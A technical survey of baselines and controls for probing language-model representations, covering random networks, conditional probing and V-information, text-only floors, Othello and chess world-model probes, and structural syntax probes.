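The within-type shuffle resembles a control function that removes context, but it keeps the size and distribution of the original vectors, which makes it easier to train both probes equally well. However, a word that occurs only once keeps its own vector, including the context, so researchers should leave such words out of the comparison. They also have to permute the training and test sets separately, or information will leak between them.

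Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes on seven language models to detect whether a short passage implied ambition, investigation, democracy or envy. For ambition, the probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B was 92% accurate. As controls, they trained probes with either randomised labels or vectors the model produced from random tokens, then tested them on the original test set. In both cases, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model.

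They took this as evidence that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. But in both controls the training labels have no relation to the vectors, so a probe of any size would have scored about 50%. Their test with smaller probes is better evidence about capacity, because the last-layer probe still scored 88% with 80 weights instead of 4,096. They acknowledge that part of the accuracy may still come from the probe.

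### Board games

Untrained networks have played a larger part in research on whether language models keep track of the world a text describes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small GPT models on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. One model learned from championship games and another from random legal games. They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The error rates below are ranges over eight layers.

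| Network | Linear probe: error | MLP probe: error |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Even the linear probes beat the 47% error of always answering "empty", but the random network shows that this means little. Its input lists the tiles that players have used, and a used tile never becomes empty again, so the input determines which tiles are occupied. A probe that knew exactly which tiles were occupied and guessed their colours by coin toss would have an error of about 23.5%, half of 47%. The linear probes on the championship model did slightly worse than that, and those on the model trained on random legal games did better by at most about 3 percentage points.

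Li, Hopkins and colleagues called the comparison between the random and trained networks the key one, and concluded from it that if the model represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". The MLP probes supported the idea that the model does represent the board, since their error fell from about 26% on the random network to as little as 1.7% on a trained one.

The conclusion about linearity turned out to be wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each tile as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. With these labels, linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% for black, white and empty. The model represents each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, so a linear probe for black and white would have to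 reverse its answer after every move. The untrained baseline could not reveal this because it compares networks under a single choice of labels.

The random-network control in Nanda and colleagues probably also went wrong, because its accuracy was only 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" scores about 53% in the earlier Othello data, and a properly trained probe should at least learn to favour the most common answer. Their other baseline, which guesses the most likely colour for each tile at each point in the game, is a fairer comparison and scored 61.8%. The linear probes easily beat it, so the paper's main result still holds.

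Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found a similar contrast in chess. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy in a trained 16-layer model and 74.7% in a randomly initialized one. Many squares are predictable without following the game, which probably accounts for much of the untrained model's score.

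Karvonen first trained a probe to predict a player's Elo rating, a measure of skill. Its average error was 150 points, which looked less promising once a probe on an untrained network got 215. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor predictor would not be far off on average. Karvonen therefore switched to separating players below 1550 from those above 2050, and probes scored 90.5% on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one. The untrained network's skill probes also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen could not explain. A rise in accuracy across layers therefore does not by itself show that a model works out a player's skill step by step.

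### Truth, dates and places

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the control to probes that separate true statements from false ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about classes of animals. The probes' AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0.

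Bao and colleagues concluded that these probes "cannot independently construct a truth direction". The result does show that the probes need something the network learned in training, at least for this topic and layer. But even a very powerful probe would probably have failed, because a random network contains no information about animals and memorising the training statements helps little with new ones. A trained network might represent the animal and the class separately, with an MLP probe computing whether they match. Random layers over trained embeddings would test this possibility better, because the probe would still have access to word meanings.

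Researchers can't randomise the weights of a model available only through a company's interface. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) use such models and randomise the examples instead. They average the vectors of early texts and of late texts, take the difference between the two averages as a time axis, and rank other texts along it. In their control, they choose the texts at random and assign them arbitrarily to the early and late groups. If the signal is real, they expect this control to give correlations near zero.

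The average correlation in this control would be zero whether or not the vectors contained information about time. Swapping the two groups reverses the axis and the sign of the correlation, and random assignment makes both versions equally likely. The spread of the correlations is more useful. If the real axis gives a stronger correlation, in either direction, than nearly all the random ones, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

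An untrained network may be too weak a baseline to settle the dispute over whether Llama-2 learned more about places and dates than which words tend to occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, and tested them on names absent from the probes' training data. A probe on a fully random network could use little beyond the fragments that names share, so a probe on Llama-2 would almost certainly do better. This would show only that Llama-2 learned some geography from text, which few people doubt. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) therefore replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, which capture associations between words but take no account of context.

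## Word embeddings, lower layers and surface features as the floor

To set a floor, researchers train a probe on a simple input, such as the static word vectors Barenholtz used, and test whether a probe on a deep layer outperforms it. They usually use the network's own embedding layer, which sets a higher bar than a fully random network because the embeddings are trained.

In the most common version, the researcher trains one probe on the deep layer and another on the embeddings, then subtracts:

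gain = score(layer) − score(embeddings)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this subtraction can hide what a layer adds.

### How subtraction can hide a gain

Suppose a toy language has four equally common labels. Each label combines a word class (noun or verb), which depends only on the word, with a sentence type (question or statement), which depends only on the context. The embeddings encode the word class, while a deep layer encodes the sentence type but no longer encodes the word's identity.

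| What the probe receives | What it can tell | Accuracy | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 25% | 2 |
| Embeddings | Noun or verb | 50% | 1 |
| Deep layer | Question or statement | 50% | 1 |
| Both | Both | 100% | 0 |

Probes on the deep layer and on the embeddings score the same, so subtracting the embedding score from the layer's gives a gain of zero. The gain is zero even though no probe could score above 50% without the deep layer.

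A layer can even score below the word embeddings while containing exactly the information that context contributes. Hewitt and colleagues describe a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so the layer would score lower than the embeddings.

Their solution, conditional probing, gives both probes the embeddings. One probe receives the embedding B joined to the layer's vector h, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros:

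conditional gain = score([B; h]) − score([B; 0])

In the toy language, this is 100% minus 50%, or 1 bit. The zeros are only padding, and a probe trained on B alone would do just as well. The layer's score is the same whether it repeats or drops what the embeddings contain.

Pimentel and colleagues' information gain over fastText also came from separate probes, which may partly explain why some of their gains were negative.

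### Information that a given probe can use

Mutual information can't describe what a deep layer contributes, since processing never increases it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore needed a measure that depends on the probe, and built on one from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). That paper's motivating example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans, although an opponent who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

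The measure, called V-information, starts with a set V of allowed functions, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of a label T, given a representation R, is the lowest cross-entropy that any function in the set can reach:

H_V(T | R) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

H_V(T) is the same quantity for functions that receive no information about R. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

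If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller set, H_V(T | R) is the true uncertainty H(T | R) plus the smallest penalty K that any probe in the set can achieve. Processing R can lower H_V(T | R) only by reducing this penalty, because it can't reduce the true uncertainty.

For example, let R be two coin tosses and let the label indicate whether they match. R determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can't separate matching from non-matching tosses and can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, so the V-information is zero. Suppose a network layer then computes a feature that is 1 when the tosses match and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can predict the label perfectly from this feature, so the V-information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this increase doesn't violate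 the data processing inequality, because the new feature only makes existing information more usable.

An MLP probe could have computed the match itself, so for MLPs the V-information was 1 bit from the start. The choice of V is therefore a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which set is correct.

They extended the measure to several inputs. Conditional probing, scored by cross-entropy, estimates

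I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

This can't be negative if the functions in V can ignore an input. A linear probe can do so by setting that input's weights to zero, but an MLP with a frozen random first layer can't, because that layer mixes the inputs together. The guarantee applies to the average over examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that for a single example, the corresponding quantity is negative if the model would predict better without the input.

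According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), estimating V-information takes only two trained models, one with the input and one without. Unlike codelength, V-information measures only how well the best probe in the set can do, not how many examples a probe needs. A researcher could combine the two ideas by computing codelengths with the embeddings joined to each layer.

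### What stays accessible in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on English text for several properties, using the embedding layer as the baseline. These are the gains for ELMo in bits:

| Property | Subtraction: ELMo1 | Subtraction: ELMo2 | Conditional: ELMo1 | Conditional: ELMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
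| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Peters et al. (2018) and Zhang and Bowman (2018) reported that ELMo1 holds more syntactic information than ELMo2. Subtracting the baseline's performance gives the same result. With conditional probing, ELMo1's lead shrinks by about half on part of speech and by more than a quarter on dependency labels.

This largely answers the question that Hewitt and Liang reopened with selectivity. They were right that easy access to word identity accounts for part of ELMo1's lead. But ELMo1 still does better than ELMo2 when both probes have the embeddings, even though ELMo2 ranked first on selectivity.

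The change is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers. The gains below come from subtracting the published V-entropies:

| Property | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subtraction | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Part of speech | Conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | Subtraction | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
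| Dependency label | Conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | Subtraction | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| Named entities | Conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | Subtraction | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| Sentiment | Conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

RoBERTa's part-of-speech gain over the baseline falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, and by 3% when measured by conditional probing. A second, more detailed set of English part-of-speech tags gave nearly the same curves.

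At layer 4, adding the embeddings reduces the remaining uncertainty about part of speech only from 0.117 to 0.109 bits, while at layer 12 it reduces it from 0.161 to 0.116 bits. The top layer has apparently lost information about the word itself, or made it harder for a linear probe to read, but kept nearly all the information that context contributed.

So claims that part of speech belongs to the lower layers, based on scores falling in higher layers, need qualifying. But conditional probing only somewhat reduces the decline for dependency labels, and it hardly changes the curves for named entities and sentiment. Sentiment scores still peak around layer 7 and drop sharply towards the top.

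The part-of-speech effect is also small in accuracy. A probe on the embeddings alone gets 90.8%, about the same as a lookup table, while layer 12 gets 96.9% alone and 97.5% with the embeddings. The estimates contain some error. On named entities at layer 8, adding the embeddings raised the uncertainty from 0.168 to 0.171 bits, which is impossible for ideal probes, so differences of a few thousandths of a bit mean little.

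A positive conditional gain doesn't prove that the network has learned grammar, either, because the baseline contains only the embedding of the word being tagged. A layer that merely mixed in the neighbouring words, as an untrained LSTM does, would also produce a gain. Running conditional probing on an untrained network too would show how much of the gain comes from such mixing.

### Floors that use only the text

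A floor can come from a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. If that classifier predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the model computed anything relevant to the label.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, pairs such a floor with a ceiling. Let T be the quantity to predict, I the model's full input and O some restricted part or description of that input. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O:

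floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The probes predicted how precisely the data determine each gene's activity, which depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. The probes reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, while sequencing depth alone reached 0.60 and 0.13. The ceiling was 0.97 on both datasets, so the probes closed 57% and 52% of the gap between the sequencing-depth baseline and the ceiling. The two results are much closer by this measure than by raw R².

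The ceiling is useful for comparing probe scores when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ. When Garg changed the data so that random error dominated, a probe's R² for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² doesn't imply a worse representation.

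Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here. With linear probes, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom shrank by almost the same proportion. The model still predicted less well on the new data. Its error rose from 3% above that of an ideal estimator, which knows how much the effects differ, to about twice that estimator's error. At least part of this rise must be due to something other than the readability of this one quantity.

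Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. If the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, the simple inputs predict it nearly as well as the full input does, so even a perfect probe can score only slightly above the floor.

### Four published claims against a text floor

Garg then computed floors for four well-known sets of probes on language models. For place names, the floor used counts of short letter sequences in the name. For statements and conversations, the floor used short sequences of letters and words. For Othello, the floor used which player had placed each disc and when, without computing which discs had since been flipped. The scores are R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

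| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 70–77% |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 63–75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −17% to 4% |
| Othello: black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello: mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
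| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| A user's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

The place scores come from Gurnee and Tegmark and cover the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. Their probes clearly beat the floor on the world map but not in New York City, because many names there contain a borough or a number that reveals the location. These scores therefore can't support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models may form maps of individual cities.

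If a probe beats a baseline built on spelling, that rules out only spelling as the explanation for its accuracy. Barenholtz's static word vectors therefore remain the harder test of whether Llama-2 has anything like a map.

In Othello, the floor suggests that the linear probe for black and white had picked up information already in the placement features. When Garg added the activations to those features, accuracy changed by −0.1 percentage points, so the activations added nothing that this probe could use. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", they added 18 points. This supports Nanda and colleagues' conclusion more directly than a comparison with a random network could, because working out the flips is all that separates the floor from a perfect score.

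The share of headroom a probe recovers depends heavily on the choice of floor, though. A nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 72% of the headroom above a floor based only on the square's position and the move number, but 45% of the headroom above the placement floor.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) had trained the truth probes. On most of their datasets, a floor using only the wording scored close to chance. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, it scored 97% to 99%, so probes trained and tested on those statements provide little evidence. Transfer to a different kind of statement is much better evidence, because cues in the wording rarely carry over and sometimes reverse. A floor trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Normalising makes no sense in such a case, so Garg compares the probe with chance instead.

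Chen and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-Chat for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Baselines that used only the wording of the conversations did about as well on all four. But language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text was bound to contain strong cues. Part of the cue was the writing style of the model that played the user, since the baselines fell to between 76% and 90% when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. Llama-2-Chat may well represent its users' attributes, but we can't tell from these data.

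These percentages are approximate. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for most tasks and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive score. The floors are probably too low, which raises the scores, because a better classifier might get more from the same text. Garg's main score also compares separate probes, so it can understate what a model adds if the activations have lost some of the simple information. For Othello, the conditional version of the score led to the same verdicts.

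### When a larger floor is easier to beat

A researcher might try to build the strongest possible floor by including every feature available. Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* shows how this can backfire. Braun wanted to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark during training, by probing for a difference between suspect items and items the model can't have seen. The floor combined four kinds of feature:

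- the average of the model's layer-0 vectors
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple counts, such as length and punctuation
- likelihoods from a separate model that had not trained on the items

Braun also used random labels to check for leaks, but the probe's real opponent is this surface classifier.

On WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia passages from before and after a training cutoff, that classifier scored about 86% without access to anything the model had computed from context. The passages differ in topic and style, so no probe result on this split can count as evidence of memorisation. On training and validation texts from the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, the classifier scored between 49% and 52%, which made a fair test possible.

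The obvious next step is to subtract the floor from the probe's accuracy. Braun simulated data with no contamination and found that the result depended on the number of features in the floor:

| Features in the floor | Floor accuracy | False alarms (target: 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

With a few hundred examples, a baseline classifier has trouble finding the useful direction among so many features. Its accuracy drops, which makes the probe seem to have found extra information. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline that learns about as efficiently as the probe. The same requirement applies to the two probes used to calculate information gain.

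Braun instead compares layers with each other, using weights that sum to zero so that the floor cancels out. But surface differences are easier to read at some layers than at others, so Braun estimated a second profile across layers from two groups of items the model had never seen, and subtracted it.

This estimate was noisy. Braun tested a model whose developers had deliberately added part of a benchmark to its training data and held back randomly chosen items for comparison. One of the four tests gave p = 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the estimated profile. None of the tests showed contamination, even where the model had seen the items 50 times. The method may be too weak, or the trace may not be linear.

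### Intention and blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed five language models on short stories in which someone is harmed. The probes predicted whether a character had acted intentionally, acted freely, foreseen the outcome, been able to prevent it, or had a duty to prevent it. For intention and duty, balanced accuracy approached 90% in the larger models, compared with 50% for chance.

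The floor was a classifier trained on sequences of three to five characters from the story's text. The probes beat it at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, but the comparison was less favourable in the two smallest models. The probes also beat probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance as expected, and generally did better than probes on activations compressed to 64 random dimensions. The compressed activations aren't really a floor, because they still come from the model.

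For the stories they built from templates, Yu and colleagues sensibly guarded against memorisation by testing each probe on a type of scenario that was absent from its training data. However, the models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the main probes read the activations after that reasoning. If a model had just written "she meant to do it", a probe could easily detect intention, whereas the floor used only the story. But probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, did slightly better on average (73.8% against 71.1%), so the written reasoning probably isn't the main explanation for the probes' results.

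I'm more worried about stories with several characters. In one example, a general, a platoon leader and a soldier are all involved in the same strike, and the dataset has a separate question about each. The floor's features come from the story alone, so its prediction is the same for all three. The probe's activations come from a prompt that names the character in question, so some of its advantage over the floor may come from that extra information.

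The character's role could then explain much of the probes' accuracy, because the templates fix some of the answers by role and the same chains of command recur across scenario types. A baseline that predicted each answer from the character's role would show how much it explains.

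## A claim followed through its controls: syntax trees in word vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019) reported in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* that ELMo and BERT encode a sentence's syntax tree in the distances between its word vectors. Other researchers have since compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser, tried it on nonsense words and applied it to language models with billions of parameters.

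### Trees as distances

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link from "was". Anyone who knows the distances between all pairs of words can rebuild the tree by connecting the words that are one link apart.

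Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a single matrix B, which maps each word's vector h to a position in a new space. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their new positions:

d_B(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true tree distances d_T, over all pairs of words in each training sentence s:

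min_B Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|

Dividing by the square of the sentence length |s| stops long sentences from dominating. The researchers turn the predictions into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that appear in this tree. The score ignores each link's direction and grammatical relation.

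In "Cats often chase birds", the other three words all attach to "chase". Suppose a probe makes these predictions:

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| cats, chase | 1 | 1.2 |
| often, chase | 1 | 0.9 |
| chase, birds | 1 | 1.1 |
| cats, often | 2 | 1.0 |
| cats, birds | 2 | 2.3 |
| often, birds | 2 | 1.8 |

The errors add up to 1.9. The loss counts each pair twice and divides by 16, which gives 0.24. The minimum spanning tree uses the predictions of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so it wrongly links "cats" to "often" and scores 67%. Linking each word to the next one would produce the same tree without any vectors, so the probe needs a word-order baseline.

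Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this worked better, but left open why it did. The example suggests a reason. If we put "chase" at the origin and the other words one unit away along perpendicular axes, the squared distance between any two of those words is 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the tree. Unsquared distances can't fit this tree. "Cats" and "often" would have to be 2 apart and each 1 from "chase", which puts "chase" halfway between them. "Chase" would also have to be halfway between "cats" and "birds", so "often" and "birds" would land on the same point, although the tree puts them 2 apart.

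### The original baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank. Besides UUAS, they reported the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, which covers all pairs of words, not just those linked in the parse tree.

| What the probe receives | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 |
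| Average of the sentence's embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Proj0 (embeddings plus an untrained recurrent layer) | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The word embeddings do much worse than word order because they don't encode position. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both tokens have the same vector, so any matrix B puts them at distance zero and the spanning tree links them.

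ELMo1 scores 17 points higher than Proj0, so ELMo's training made the trees easier to extract. The information is also fairly compact, since mapping the vectors to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no gain.

Hewitt and Manning concluded that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the geometry of these models, but the scores support a weaker claim. If 82.5% of links are right and errors are independent, only about 2% of sentences with 20 links would be fully correct. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but many long sentences must still contain mistakes. The paper also had no control task, because Hewitt and Liang introduced theirs for dependency edges later that year. The blog post more cautiously describes a probe as testing only whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

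### The probe against a parser

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether finding syntax needs a specially designed probe. They kept the matrix B and the distance function but trained them with a standard parsing loss:

loss = (total predicted distance over the true tree's links) − (total over the minimum spanning tree's links)

This is zero when the spanning tree is the true tree. They trained both versions on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser scored higher on UUAS in seven of the nine, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe scored higher on distance correlation in all nine.

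The ranking changed because the two losses penalise different errors. In "The dogs chase birds", the tree is a chain, with "the" and "birds" three links apart. Suppose the parser predicts a distance of 1 for each link, 2 for pairs two links apart, and 1.5 for "the" and "birds". The spanning tree is correct, so the parser's loss is zero and its UUAS is 100%. But the parser places "the" closer to "birds" than to "chase", which lowers the distance correlation. The structural probe's loss would penalise that error. However, in a sentence of 20 words, only 19 of the 190 pairs are links, so this loss depends mostly on pairs that UUAS doesn't measure.

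Hall Maudslay and colleagues checked this by counting the links between words in each predicted tree, which turned the trees back into distances. This removed the parser's disadvantage, and the average correlations differed by only 0.0006.

They tentatively recommended UUAS, which makes sense for measuring how many links are recoverable. However, Hewitt and Manning had proposed that every pair of words has the right distance, and the correlation tests that hypothesis more directly. The parser's success therefore doesn't refute their hypothesis, but it does show that a structural probe's UUAS can badly underestimate how many links a linear map could recover. The comparison included no baseline representations, so it doesn't show that the parser found 11 points' worth of extra syntax in BERT. The parser might have gained as much on vectors from an untrained network.

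### Replacing the words with nonsense

Either method could be relying on what words mean instead of on sentence structure. A probe might link "eat" to "bread" just because such words often go together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", a poem full of invented words like "slithy" and "toves".

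They added regular English endings to one-syllable pseudowords that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility, which gave them 1,361 invented word forms. They used these to replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English web treebank, matching detailed grammatical categories such as plural noun or present participle. For example, "The dogs are chasing the birds" might become "The frabs are snelking the dorfs". The function words, endings and word order still show how the sentence fits together, so the original tree remains correct.

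Hall Maudslay and Cotterell probed the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They trained the probes on 9,444 normal sentences and tested them on both versions of the test sentences. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation and the parser by UUAS. One of their baselines was a majority tree, made of the links most common in training sentences of the same length.

The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still beat a baseline of fastText vectors with position information by 20.4 points, so much of what the parser recovered did not depend on familiar words. The structural probe had less of a lead to lose:

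| Model | Lead over the majority tree, normal sentences | Lead, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank by 53% on nonsense words, but its correlation fell by only 0.041. The majority tree is chosen by sentence length alone, so it scores the same on normal and nonsense sentences. The percentage is large because BERT led by only 0.078 on normal sentences. In the 2019 experiment, BERT-large led the best baseline by 0.13, but on a different corpus and without a majority tree for comparison. How close the majority tree comes to BERT is at least as much of a problem for the original claim as BERT's fall on nonsense words.

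### Are nonsense words a fair test?

The scores may have fallen because nonsense words take the model outside its training data. BERT wasn't trained on words like "snelking" and may produce poor vectors for the whole sentence, which would lower the scores even if the probe had never relied on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accepted that the fall doesn't show that the models lack syntax. They thought a proper test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they didn't have enough pseudowords.

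The way Hall Maudslay and Cotterell handled split words strengthens the reply. Language models split unfamiliar words into fragments, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the first fragment's vector, whereas Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of all the fragments. A grammatical ending such as "-ing" is often in a later fragment. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for the first fragment can't contain anything about the ending. This may partly explain why GPT-2 did so badly with the structural probe.

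Nonsense words also affect models when no probe is used. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well models handle hierarchical grammars and grammars based on linear word order. With nonsense words, the advantage of hierarchical grammars shrank considerably but persisted in every model. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), which extends the probing test to five languages, assumes some drop in scores and examines whether it differs between models like BERT and models like GPT-2.

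Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, used real words and found that a word's surprisal, meaning how unexpected it is in its context, had little effect on whether a probe recovered its links. If probes depended heavily on plausible combinations of meanings, surprisal should have had a larger effect. This makes the unfamiliar forms of nonsense words a more likely cause of the fall. It doesn't rule out a role for word knowledge, because an unexpected real word still has a trained vector that reflects how people normally use it.

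### Larger language models

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also used a polar probe, which adds the direction and type of each link. Both probes did far better than a baseline based on word order, but they were biased towards linking nearby words. In simple sentences, separating the subject from its verb by a few adverbs cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For links ten levels deep in the tree, the probes did no better than distances between the raw activations, which require no training.

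A single extra noun often caused the polar probe to make errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and it got more trees wrong than right. The 2019 blog post had shown four sentences in which the subject and verb stayed close together in BERT-large despite intervening nouns. Diego-Simón and colleagues found the problem somewhat milder in BERT-large, which uses context from both directions, but their much larger test shows that the pattern in those four sentences doesn't hold generally. The probes may cause part of the problem, since most links in their training data connect adjacent words.

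Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, repeated the original method on the Penn Treebank with five models. These are the UUAS scores at each model's best layer:

| Model | UUAS |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 |

All five are at least 27 points above the 48.9% that Hewitt and Manning got from word order, so the basic result replicates well. Model size made little difference, and GPT-J, with six billion parameters, scored lower than the much smaller BERT-base.

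The averages hide large differences between grammatical relations. The probes recovered fixed expressions such as "as well as" most reliably and did worst on links between clauses. In BERT-base, three properties of a relation explained 74% of the variation: how far apart its words usually are, how much that distance varies, and how diverse its head words (the words that others attach to) are. Relations with more diverse head words scored lower even after accounting for distance. Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax, which fits the suspicion that probes partly rely on particular words.

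They also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, and got a UUAS of only 9.3%. They took this as evidence that their other results don't simply reflect the treebank. But the score is suspiciously low, about what guessing would get. A random tree over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or about 9.5% with about 21 words per sentence. ELMo's word embeddings scored 26.8% without any information about word order, and a model trained on shuffled text should still have useful word vectors. A technical fault could explain the result as easily as a lack of syntactic information.

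In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with higher probe scores are better at grammar. They tested 32 models of up to eight billion parameters on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and checked whether each model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The structural probe's UUAS explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

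Their control was a probe trained to predict how similar two words' static vectors are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. UUAS did predict accuracy on one of the 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself". But the control probe, which had nothing to do with syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation means little. A structural probe's score is therefore a poor way to rank models by grammatical ability, even if the trees the probe recovers are real.

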